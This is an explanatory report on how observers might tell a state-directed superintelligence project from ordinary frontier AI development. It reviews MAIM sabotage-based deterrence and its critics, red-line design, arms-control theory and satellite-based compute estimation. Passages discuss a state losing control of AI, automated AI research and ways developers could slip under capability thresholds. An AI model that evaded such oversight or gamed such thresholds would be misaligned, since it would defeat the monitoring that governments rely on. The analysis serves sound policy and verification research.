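# Telling a National Superintelligence Project from Ordinary AI Development: Candidate Metrics and Why They Are Hard to Define

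## What is a national superintelligence project, and who needs to recognise one?

A national superintelligence project is a state-directed effort to build superintelligence, a still hypothetical form of AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Frontier AI development is the existing industry, currently made up mostly of companies, that builds and improves the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. A state project would probably grow out of that industry and use the same chips, electricity and researchers, so an outsider may find it hard to tell which of the two is under way.

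In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a state programme to build AI that matches or surpasses people at every mental task. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a strategy paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that states would sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, and proposed using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. The threat can deter states only if both sides have some idea of which AI projects it covers.

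### Two conditions, four combinations

Whether a state "directs" an effort is partly a matter of degree. It clearly does when officials set the goal and decide who gets the money, the computers and the finished system. Much of what governments do with AI falls short of this. In June 2026, for example, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed agencies to protect federal infrastructure against AI-enabled risks and to work with the private sector on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Working with a company on security does not by itself give the state control over the company's goals.

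The aim is a separate matter from the direction, and the two can come apart in either way:

| | Aims at superintelligence | Does not aim at superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **The state directs it** | A national superintelligence project. No government has acknowledged one; the programme that the commission urged on Congress in 2024 would come close | The Genesis Mission, a US government programme that applies AI to science |
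| **The state does not direct it** | Frontier work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | A bank that trains a model to catch card fraud |

The private companies in the grid are open about their aims. Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are "explicitly aiming" at systems that exceed human performance at most cognitive tasks, a bar somewhat lower than superintelligence. Their paper is a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) go further in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, claiming that most frontier companies are planning for automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors with little or no human work. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on how AI that helps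 to make smarter AI could turn "a temporary lead" into "a durable advantage", and OpenAI's Sam Altman on doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". Altman's sentence begins with "if", and both passages read more like expectations than plans, so the quotations are a bit weaker than the claim they support. They do show that the heads of both companies publicly discuss the step beyond human-level AI.

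Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Wang, now chief AI officer of Meta, recently warned that superintelligence is coming soon and urged leaders not to hand society over to it. An observer who looked only for the aim of building superintelligence would therefore find it in several private companies but learn nothing about any state.

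State direction alone is also a misleading sign of a national superintelligence project, as the Genesis Mission shows. Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery, according to TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative*. Huxiu's Chinese report *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) says that the Department of Energy picked 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications in July 2026, and that the White House put the federal commitment at over $5 billion. American officials compared the programme's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. But universities lead 168 of the projects and national laboratories 87, on subjects such as fusion, new materials and quantum computing, and the target is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years.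 The programme's AI systems are supposed to read the literature, propose hypotheses and run experiments, and Huxiu says the aim is not to train a bigger chatbot.

Official vocabulary makes an American superintelligence project harder to recognise, because the government uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. In September 2026, Trump ordered the whole executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" wherever it used to write "artificial intelligence". Giella explains that the new term takes over the old legal definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, including a spam filter. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. Unless a narrower definition takes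 hold, the term's appearance in an American government document is not evidence that the government aims to build superintelligence. For example, on the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* website, the administration declares that the country is in a race for "Super Intelligence" and intends to win it, and presents the Genesis Mission, which unites 15 federal agencies, as its flagship science initiative. A foreign analyst who took these words at face value would report a national superintelligence project.

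### The 2024 recommendation

Congress set up the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report each year on how trade with China affects national security. The commission is advisory and cannot start programs itself. Its *2024 Report to Congress*, delivered on 19 November 2024, made 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI).

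AGI usually means AI about as capable as a person in all domains. The commissioners started from that meaning, describing systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, but then added that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to superintelligence. Congress would also establish and fund the programme, so the proposal nearly meets both conditions. That makes it the best written description of what an American national superintelligence project might look like.

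The project the commissioners proposed would have looked much like ordinary AI development. They asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also asked that the secretary of defense give a "DX rating" to items that AI development needs. Under US defence procurement rules, suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before any others. Private companies would therefore have kept doing the work in their own buildings, with public money and priority access to supplies, and most of the change would have been in contracts and paperwork.

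All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report, but the vote covered the whole document, so it does not show how strongly they supported this recommendation. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that the commission gave no specific investment strategies, and quoted one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, as saying that "China is racing towards AGI". That would be true whether several Chinese companies were racing or Beijing had ordered them to, and those two cases need to be separated. Still, Axios (2025) described the commission's annual report as a roadmap for Congress, and after November 2024 a foreign government could point to an official American body that wanted the state to run the effort to build AGI.

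### Who has to decide something

At least three groups need a clear boundary between a national superintelligence project and ordinary AI development because they have decisions to make. They do not all need the same half of the definition.

The most dangerous decision is a rival state's choice of whether to threaten or attack. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues that a state with sole access to AI scientists and engineers better than any human ones could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even escape nuclear deterrence. If the state lost control of the AI, its neighbours would also be in danger. Rivals therefore have a reason to act before the project succeeds, whichever outcome they expect, and promises of peaceful intent will not reassure them.

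They also have the means. Hendrycks and Khoja, restating the argument in September 2025, point out that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. They add that security at most AI companies is lax and that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A hostile state could quietly interfere with a training run (the long computation that produces a model) or destroy the data centre. The three authors expect that knowing this will restrain everybody, and they call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

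The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine under which neither side dares to strike first because the other would retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that the mechanism differs. Under MAIM, the sabotage pre-empts the feared event, and it can deter even if the victim never learns who was responsible. They do not think the stand-off will remain stable without further effort. They want states to agree on ladders of escalation, so that a small interference does not turn straight into a war, and to open their data centres to some outside observation. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a summary for general readers, also lists building data centres away from cities among the measures.

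Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call on states to distinguish "destabilizing AI projects" from acceptable uses of AI, since a state that felt free to sabotage any data centre would be attacking its rival's economy. They give no list of metrics, but their leading example is automated AI research, which they call "intelligence recursion". Hendrycks and Khoja describe the clear case as a "huge fleet" of AIs that engineer the next generation with full autonomy. They do not say how many AIs make a huge fleet, how much human help would mean the AIs were not fully autonomous, or what a satellite or a spy would see. They consider some vagueness useful in a red line, which is an activity that a state says, or lets others infer, it will respond to. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* criticises MAIM's red lines as unclear and impossible to monitor.

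Who directs the project matters less than one might expect. Automated AI research inside a private company would also frighten a rival, because the state where the company is based could take over the results. Who is in charge still affects how the rival should judge the other state's intentions, and whether its diplomats should be talking to a government that gives the orders or to one that could stop a company and hasn't.

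A treaty body would face the same problem with less urgency. Barnett and Scher want governments to build, and at some point use, what they call an Off Switch, the technical and legal means to halt frontier AI everywhere. They list two open questions about enforcement: which computing power inspectors would need to monitor once a halt began, and how governments could ensure that known computing power was not used to break it. Such a halt would bind companies as well as states, so a forbidden training run would be a violation whoever ran it. The treaty body would then have to decide whether a government had cheated by directing the run or had merely failed to police its own industry. Some people who are not seeking a halt also want tools like these. In *Import AI 473* (September 2026), Clark summarised a strategy paper from RAND, an American policy research organisation, which recommends that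 the United States keep its options open on the way to superintelligence. The paper's proposals include better ways to understand frontier AI at home and abroad, and technology to verify possible future agreements.

Legislatures and voters may want to know whether their own government is running a national project, which for them depends mainly on whether the state is directing the work. Barnett and Scher, writing in May 2025, describe a "US National Project" as one possible future, in which the government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. They count an authoritarian seizure of power among the ways it could go wrong. They contrast it with a "Light-Touch" world, similar to the world when they wrote, in which companies develop AI with limited government intervention. Citizens would have grounds for complaint if their government began a national project they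 hadn't voted for, even if no foreign power objected.

American politicians have started to draw distinctions based mostly on the technology rather than on who controls it. Giella reports that in the first days of December 2026 Representative Ted Lieu said Congress would not adopt Trump's term except for a large language model at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Both positions require a test for what counts as superintelligence, and a ban would need one that works before superintelligence exists.

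### Indicators, thresholds and the two kinds of mistake

None of these people can observe a national superintelligence project directly, because its two defining features are an intention and a chain of command. They have to infer both from things they can see. An indicator is an observable fact that is more likely if such a project exists than if it does not. In symbols, a fact E is an indicator when

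P(E | project) > P(E | no project),

and the larger the first probability is in relation to the second, the more an observer learns from seeing E.

Before September 2026, the phrase "race for Super Intelligence" on a government website would have been a fair indicator of a national superintelligence project, since a government without one had little reason to write it. Once American agencies were under orders to use "Super Intelligence" for all AI, they were almost as likely to publish the phrase without a project as with one. The indicator therefore lost most of its value, although nothing had changed in any laboratory.

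Many candidate indicators are quantities, such as money spent or chips used, so someone has to choose a threshold, the value at which an observer or a treaty starts to treat an activity differently. Suppose a treaty body treated any state AI programme with more than $1 billion of public money as a suspected superintelligence project. The Genesis Mission would easily exceed that threshold, causing a false alarm, in which an observer concludes that a project exists when it does not. Raising the threshold to $50 billion would exclude the Genesis Mission, but it might also exclude a real project along the lines of the 2024 recommendation if the companies provided most of the funding. The treaty body would then have made a missed detection, failing to recognise a project that does exist.

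As long as the observer relies on that one number, moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other. A treaty body might choose a middle value and debate the doubtful cases in committee. A rival under MAIM has less room for error, because a false alarm could lead it to attack an ordinary data centre, and a missed detection could mean it learns of somebody else's superintelligence only after it has been built. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that seeing what a rival is doing will be harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges.

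## Is there a real line between the two, and must it be precise?

States faced a version of this problem long before AI, with technologies whose civilian and military forms look alike. In *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 political science study, Vaynman and Volpe asked why treaties limit some of these technologies and not others. They traced much of the difference to two properties of the technology.

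Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It is high when the two look different, are made differently, are kept in different places and take a long time to convert into each other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship because it has heavy guns and armour. But a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and an outsider can't tell from the building which its owners intend. The less distinguishable a technology is, the more closely inspectors have to look.

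Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces, which depends on how many uses it has and how cheap each additional use is. The more integrated a technology is, the more inspectors learn by accident. An inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about the country's other forces, but an inspector at a drone factory may learn about many kinds of military drone and much commercial engineering as well. States therefore resist inspections of highly integrated technology even when they are complying with the treaty.

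The two properties together give four predictions:

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects for a treaty. Example: long-range missiles after 1970 | Treaties are possible with intrusive inspections. Example: nuclear technology |
| **Many uses** | Treaties are possible if states watch from outside or restrict inspections. Example: warships | A "dead zone" with almost no workable treaties. Example: cyber weapons |

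Vaynman and Volpe tested the predictions on 24 weapons technologies, which made 29 cases because some technologies changed category over time. They graded 23 cases as strong support, one as moderate and five as neutral. That is a good result, although they did the grading themselves and some of the predictions were easy to get right. For instance, they count the lack of any treaty on motor vehicles as strong support, but list no attempt to negotiate one.

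Their history of rockets is more persuasive, because the same technology moved from one category to another. In 1962, American intelligence reported that the Soviet space and military programmes used the same boosters and launch sites. When the two governments discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the Americans wanted to inspect both space and missile sites, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, space rockets had grown larger and still launched from open pads, while missiles had moved into hardened silos. In a 1971 estimate, American analysts easily told the two apart, which Vaynman and Volpe attribute to changes in the rockets rather than to better satellites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

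By contrast, peaceful and hostile satellite technology became harder to tell apart. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. A line between permitted and forbidden technology can evidently appear or vanish within a decade as designs change.

Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall into the dead zone. They expect any sign of military purpose to be buried in the code, and AI to be part of so many products and weapons that no state will open it to inspectors. They suggest that states regulate how other states use AI instead of what they build, though they accept that a state could then respond only after the damage was done. That approach is a poor fit for superintelligence if, as MAIM's proponents fear, the first state to have it could leave its rivals unable to respond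 at all.

The prediction is an extrapolation, though. Vaynman and Volpe's data cover weapons and the vehicles that carry them, but not technologies that only help weapons work better, which is how they describe AI. They excluded these because states gain little from limiting them, so a lack of treaties would prove nothing. Superintelligence might be different, since states could gain a great deal from limiting it. Their categories are also military and civilian, and a national superintelligence project might be either or both.

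*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), written at OpenAI, applies the two properties to each stage of developing the large general-purpose models behind systems like ChatGPT. Among the inputs, computing power offers the best chance of telling uses apart, but computers that model the climate can also simulate a military campaign. Similarly, a trained model for medical diagnosis could help with battlefield triage. Hickey adds that integration matters mostly once people deploy a system. One could therefore argue that superintelligence, which nobody has deployed, might be easier to control than the AI already in use.

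### The case for a visible line

Katzke and Futerman (2024) make that argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. They agree with Vaynman and Volpe, for much the same reasons, that arms control for AI in general will probably fail. But they think a superintelligence project would belong in the best category, with high distinguishability and low integration.

On distinguishability, they expect such a project to need the very largest data centres, full of chips that outsiders could identify as AI chips. Satellites could see the construction, so a state would give away no new secrets by letting others look at it. On integration, they point out that no army or industry can depend on superintelligence before it exists. A state could also keep the computers that train it separate from those that run military AI, so that inspectors of the training computers would learn little about the military ones.

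They add a caveat to the point about data centres. The project will be harder to spot if developers learn to train superintelligence on many scattered computers, or if better algorithms greatly reduce the computing it takes. They treat this as a possible future problem and limit their claim to how companies developed frontier AI in 2024.

Even without those changes, the argument doesn't fully support the summary's claim that a superintelligence project is "highly distinguishable from civilian AI applications". The body of the paper says only that it would likely be distinguishable from *most* civilian AI development. The exceptions include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which do civilian work and also use some of the largest data centres. Size would help an observer tell a frontier developer from a bank with a fraud-detection model, but not help much in telling a frontier company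 from a state project.

Katzke and Futerman don't need that second separation, because they want a treaty to cover every project that develops frontier general-purpose systems. But a rival under MAIM needs it, or something like it, to leave ordinary AI development alone.

### The smooth-progress objection

There may also be no gap between useful AI and superintelligence. Each generation of models does more of the world's work than the last, including more of the work of building its successor. The Manhattan Project contributed almost nothing to the economy while it was under way, whereas a superintelligence project would probably produce valuable systems every few months. The government in charge would be tempted to use them in the country's companies and armed forces. If it did, they would be widely used in both long before the project achieved superintelligence.

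AI development in late 2026 looks more like this than like the picture in *The Manhattan Trap*. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering, and that this is arguably an early stage of AI improving itself. Those agents are ordinary commercial products. A retailer can use one to fix its website while the company that made it uses much the same system to build its successor. An inspector examining the tools of AI research would be examining a product that a large part of the software industry relies on.

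Katzke and Futerman could reply that smooth progress also makes the project less dangerous. They hold that superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage only if its abilities rose very quickly, since other states would keep up with gradual progress. The line might therefore matter less in the cases where it is hardest to see. One of the MAIM authors, in a comment on an article by two critics of the idea, gives a reason to doubt this. If AI research itself speeds up, a lead of a few months could become a large gap in ability. Development might then look smooth for years and turn dangerous within months, with no single step marking the change.

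Integration could also fall without any government's involvement, if companies stopped selling their best models. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. By their main count, 17 expected companies or governments increasingly to reserve the AI systems with the most advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. By a stricter count, of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half expected the models to stay internal and a fifth expected public release. The usual reasons for keeping a model internal were that selling it would help competitors and that its owner could make better use of the scarce computing power. Others thought companies would need the revenue too much to hold a model back. If the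 majority is right, a private company could look like a secret national project for purely commercial reasons.

An observer can currently draw a fairly real line around frontier AI, but no clear technical line within it separates ordinary development from a bid for superintelligence. Governments could perhaps create one, as the designers of missiles and space rockets did unintentionally, by agreeing, for example, to train new models and serve customers in separate buildings. Until they do, anyone who wants a line inside frontier AI has to choose where to put it.

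### Seven conditions for a threat

Where a rival puts the line matters most if it intends to enforce it by sabotage. David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI essay on MAIM in April 2025, drew up a checklist from the general theory of deterrence. For a threat to work:

1. The other state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The state making the threat can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
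4. Others believe that it is able to carry out the threat.
5. Others believe that it is willing to.
6. The threatened cost exceeds what the other state expects to gain.
7. The other state's decisions respond to costs and benefits.

Abecassis illustrates the terms with American efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Washington is deliberately unclear about what it would do, but the implied red line is the start of a large-scale attack, which would be hard to miss.

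MAIM also has trouble with the last four conditions. Developers can restart a sabotaged training run from a saved copy, so sabotage may cause only a delay. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that Abecassis knew of, spying, cyberattacks and even missile strikes had not stopped AI development. A government that expects either to dominate the world or to be at a rival's mercy may not mind a delay much. It might still hold back if it dislikes taking risks, which Abecassis counts in MAIM's favour. But the essay's main objection is to the red lines.

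Automated AI research, the MAIM proposal's own example of a line, comes late in the process. If it could produce a decisive weapon within days or weeks, the unwanted action would be nearly complete when the line was crossed, and a rival would have little time to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months or years, which would be enough to intervene. Neither side can show that its estimate is right, and a state that relied on the longer one would be taking a large risk.

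A rival could instead forbid the development of any model *capable* of such research. Abecassis objects that AI abilities tend to improve together. A company trying to train the best programming model on the market will probably also make that model better at AI research, whether or not it wants to. The ban would therefore have to cover general progress, including the commercial progress that MAIM is meant to protect.

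It would also be hard to predict which training run would cross the line. Developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities, which is a much narrower skill than AI research. A model can also improve after its main training run, because further training, or software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks, can bring out abilities its developers did not foresee. A reassuring test result may therefore be out of date six months later. A foreign government would find all this harder to judge than the developers do, because it cannot examine the model directly and has to rely on intercepted messages and spies' accounts of what the developers believe.

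Small steps are hard to respond to, even for a government with good information. Abecassis borrows the term "salami slicing" from disputes such as those over Ukraine and Taiwan, in which a state advances in increments too small to justify a response. AI progress is similarly gradual, with each new model speeding up its developers' research a little more. Suppose a rival announced that it would act once AI did "most" of a company's research. It might see estimates of 45%, 50% and 55% in successive months, each with a wide margin of error, even though the company had not started doing anything new.

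A precise number can end up measuring the wrong thing. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger itself. For example, if a government banned any model that scores above 80% on a test of research skills, developers could keep a model at 79% while improving it at everything the test leaves out. A model that scored 81% could also turn out to be harmless. Another interviewee expected any ability threshold set today to look "pretty silly" in hindsight.

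The interviewees were divided on whether red lines are a good idea, and five clearly preferred rules that make companies report what they are doing. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the sample was not random, so the split is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think, though the argument about concrete red lines does not depend on how many people accept it.

Abecassis also sees a problem with how a rival would get its information. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. But the threat has force only if the state making it can tell when the line has been crossed, which it needs the inspections to do. The way around this, according to Abecassis, would be to threaten things with no clear connection to dangerous AI, such as other AI projects or other industries. States would resist this as blackmail, and any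 openness gained this way would itself need careful checking.

The problem is not entirely circular, because a state can learn something without inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to start from spying and other unilateral means and to develop into agreed verification later. Satellite pictures of an enormous new data centre might justify a demand to look inside, but they wouldn't show whether anybody there had automated AI research. A rival with only those pictures could therefore credibly threaten the data centre but not the research. This is one reason Abecassis would move the line back to chip production or to large concentrations of computing power.

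### Can a vague line deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not require a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not specified exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has yet taken down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also note that the law uses many deliberately loose words, such as "reasonable", that still restrain people. They say tax law is one of the few areas that avoids such terms, and that it is particularly fragile.

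Neither example transfers well to AI. The power grid may have survived for other reasons, such as the difficulty of the attack or the lack of a war. More importantly, if the grid did fail, both governments would know within minutes, even if they were unsure how much damage would bring a nuclear response. But a rival watching an AI project may not know whether the event it fears has happened. "Reasonable" works in law partly because a court hears evidence from both sides and decides what the word meant in that case. The United States and China have no such court, so each would judge the dispute for itself.

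Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, see another danger in the same American policy. In 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike, so a Chinese cyberattack on an American AI project could cross a red line that nobody has located precisely. A vague line might therefore deter the sabotage as well as the project.

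Wildeford and Delaney's broader complaint is that AI development has no equivalent of an unmistakable nuclear strike. They consider the nuclear line clear and visible even for states that are not allowed nuclear weapons, where the forbidden act is building one. The MAIM author who commented on their article replied that red lines can evolve through official and unofficial talks in which each state explains which projects it finds most threatening. Hendrycks and Khoja take the same view, but accept that a line can be too vague to be useful. They give "AGI" as an example of a threshold that would not shape anyone's expectations.

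If talks fail, they say, early and limited acts of sabotage can signal to the other side that it has gone too far. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that anonymous sabotage can deter, because a failed training run with no visible culprit looks much like a technical fault. To send a message, the saboteur has to let the victim work out roughly who did it and why, which risks retaliation.

The victim must also understand what the attack is meant to signal. In an earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that there may always be someone who has not "got the word". A government that had never heard of the idea might mistake a limited cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a war.

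The fullest weighing of both sides comes from one of the two critics. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument for MAIM into three steps, using the case of an American lead:

- China expects a superintelligent America to leave it almost powerless (about 70% likely).
- If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
- If so, the United States backs down and does not risk a world war (about 60%).

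Multiplied together, these give about 25%. One reason given for doubting the second step is the lack of clear red lines, since the United States could add computing power gradually and never give China an obvious moment to act.

Delaney counters that nobody has said exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, yet Russia is probably more cautious than it would be if intrusions went unpunished. China could also begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would show where its line was and leave time to negotiate. The airspace example has the same weakness as the power grid example, since a border is a precise line and radar can show when an aircraft has crossed it. The argument from gradual escalation is stronger because it requires only that the rival can guess why it is being attacked.

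Delaney does not say how much of the doubt about the second step, whether China would act, comes from unclear red lines. Even if clearer lines made China certain to act, the overall probability would rise only to 0.7 × 1 × 0.6, or 42%. The gain would be larger if clearer lines also made the United States more likely to back down, which they might. By these estimates, precision would help MAIM considerably, but MAIM could still fail in many other ways.

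### Which decisions need a precise line

How precise a metric must be depends on how it will be used. An intelligence agency deciding which data centres to watch needs hardly any precision, because watching an ordinary one for a month only wastes some effort. Diplomats can also manage with a rough metric, and may prefer one, since it lets them ask about a worrying project without committing their government to a response. Both can act on several weak indicators that point the same way.

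Sabotage requires the strongest evidence, because a mistaken attack could start a war. A government can keep its exact threshold private, and the examples of cyberattacks and airspace suggest that a rival may be more careful if it does not know how far it can go. But the government has to be confident that the activity it fears is taking place, because uncertainty about the facts mostly leads to mistakes. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They think war would be more likely if the other side's AI were evidently improving itself at great speed. A metric that could show this would therefore make attacks on real projects more likely and attacks on imaginary ones less likely.

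Developers are in the best position to use precise thresholds of ability, because they can test their own models. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), AI companies have published safety frameworks in which specific abilities trigger measures such as a pause in deployment or tighter security. If a company sets a threshold badly, it can revise it the following year. The same paper mentions the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for "clear and verifiable" thresholds for the whole world. Those are much harder to verify, because outsiders would have to check companies or states that might want to mislead them.

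A treaty needs the most precise wording, because two governments that distrust each other have to read it the same way. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A missile with a range of 490 kilometres is about as dangerous as one with a range of 510, but both governments could tell which of the two the treaty allowed. A treaty on AI could likewise limit a quantity that matches the danger only roughly, as long as both sides can measure it and the limit is low enough to leave a margin. Such a limit would forbid some harmless work. The parties would also have to keep lowering it as computers and algorithms improve, or developers could build increasingly capable systems without exceeding it.

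Precise wording does not require perfect detection. Katzke and Futerman model the choice between racing and holding back as a game in which each side would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and when only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table prints the 2 and the 0 the other way round, which would contradict their description of the game.) If *p* is the probability that the other side is holding back, then holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is the better choice when

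10*p* > *p* + 1, or *p* > 1/9.

A state could therefore keep to the treaty even if it thought cheating fairly likely. This result depends heavily on valuing winning alone at 2, which reflects the paper's claim that winning the race would be a disaster even for the winner. A government that valued winning alone at 9 would need *p* to be above 1/2. So the more attractive a government finds superintelligence, the better its inspectors have to be. But better inspectors would not help in a dispute over whether the treaty covered a particular training run, because each government could believe that it was complying and that the other was not.

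## Can chips, data centres and electricity tell them apart?

A treaty limit, or a red line that a rival could police, needs a quantity that outsiders can measure. Computing power is the usual candidate, because frontier AI runs on specialised chips that few companies make and that need large buildings and a lot of electricity. Analysts count these chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. They can now estimate a large site's capacity fairly well from public information alone. It is less clear that these estimates help anyone recognise a national superintelligence project, since private companies own the largest known sites.

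### From chip sales to a count of chips

An estimate starts with the world's supply of AI chips. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research group Epoch AI, estimates how many Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered, using company earnings, remarks to investors and press reports. Most of its 90% ranges run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. The estimates are most certain for Nvidia, which publishes the most, and least certain for Amazon's own chips. Sales figures give a world total and a rough share for each large buyer, but they don't show where the chips are.

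Customs and procurement records can follow some chips across borders. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, a tiny part of the trade if Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is even roughly right. It estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of all the computing power in China. The top of that range is more than five times the bottom, so records of sales and shipments are much weaker evidence when a country buys chips secretly.

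The next step, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes in detail, is to find the buildings. Most leads come from news reports and company announcements. After reading that Amazon had sites somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the analysts searched free satellite images for freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings they found with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. An AI data centre differs from a warehouse in having rows of cooling units with large fans, a line of backup generators and an electrical substation. (In China the substation usually sits inside a building, but the cables coming out of it are still visible.)

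Nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat, so the cooling equipment shows roughly how much power the computers can use:

IT power = (capacity of one cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

"IT power" means the power for the computing hardware alone, and the overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their formula, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, gave 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. But when they mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, though each can house tens of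 thousands of chips.

The electricity supply provides a check. American companies need air-quality permits for backup generators and gas turbines, and the permits often list each machine's capacity. For Colossus 2, a Memphis site owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, chip counts in a stock-market filing imply 946 MW of IT power. The cooling on site could support about 850 MW and the power equipment about 900 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. The three methods agree within about 10%, which is fairly convincing, but a secret site would have no stock-market filing.

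The last step converts megawatts into chips, and chips into H100-equivalents:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × overhead for servers and networking)

H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is the H100's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, the format that Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use. The estimate is weakest on the type of chip. Satellites cannot see it, so Epoch AI usually infers it from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. Chip names can also cause errors. Nvidia's GB200 contains two B200 processors, so a press report of "50,000 GB200s" could be out by a factor of two, depending on what the reporter counted.

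The type of chip makes a large difference, as these late-2026 estimates show. The American rows come from Epoch AI's directory of large sites, and the Chinese row comes from its *Huawei Horinger*. The last column is a simple division.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power | H100-equivalents | Per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
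| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |

New Carlisle uses the most power but ranks third in computing, because Amazon fills it with its own chips. An analyst who estimated Horinger's computing from its power alone, using Abilene's ratio of computing to power, would credit Huawei with about 210,000 H100-equivalents, more than two and a half times Epoch AI's figure. A treaty that limited megawatts would therefore restrict computing much more in a country with inefficient chips than in one with efficient chips.

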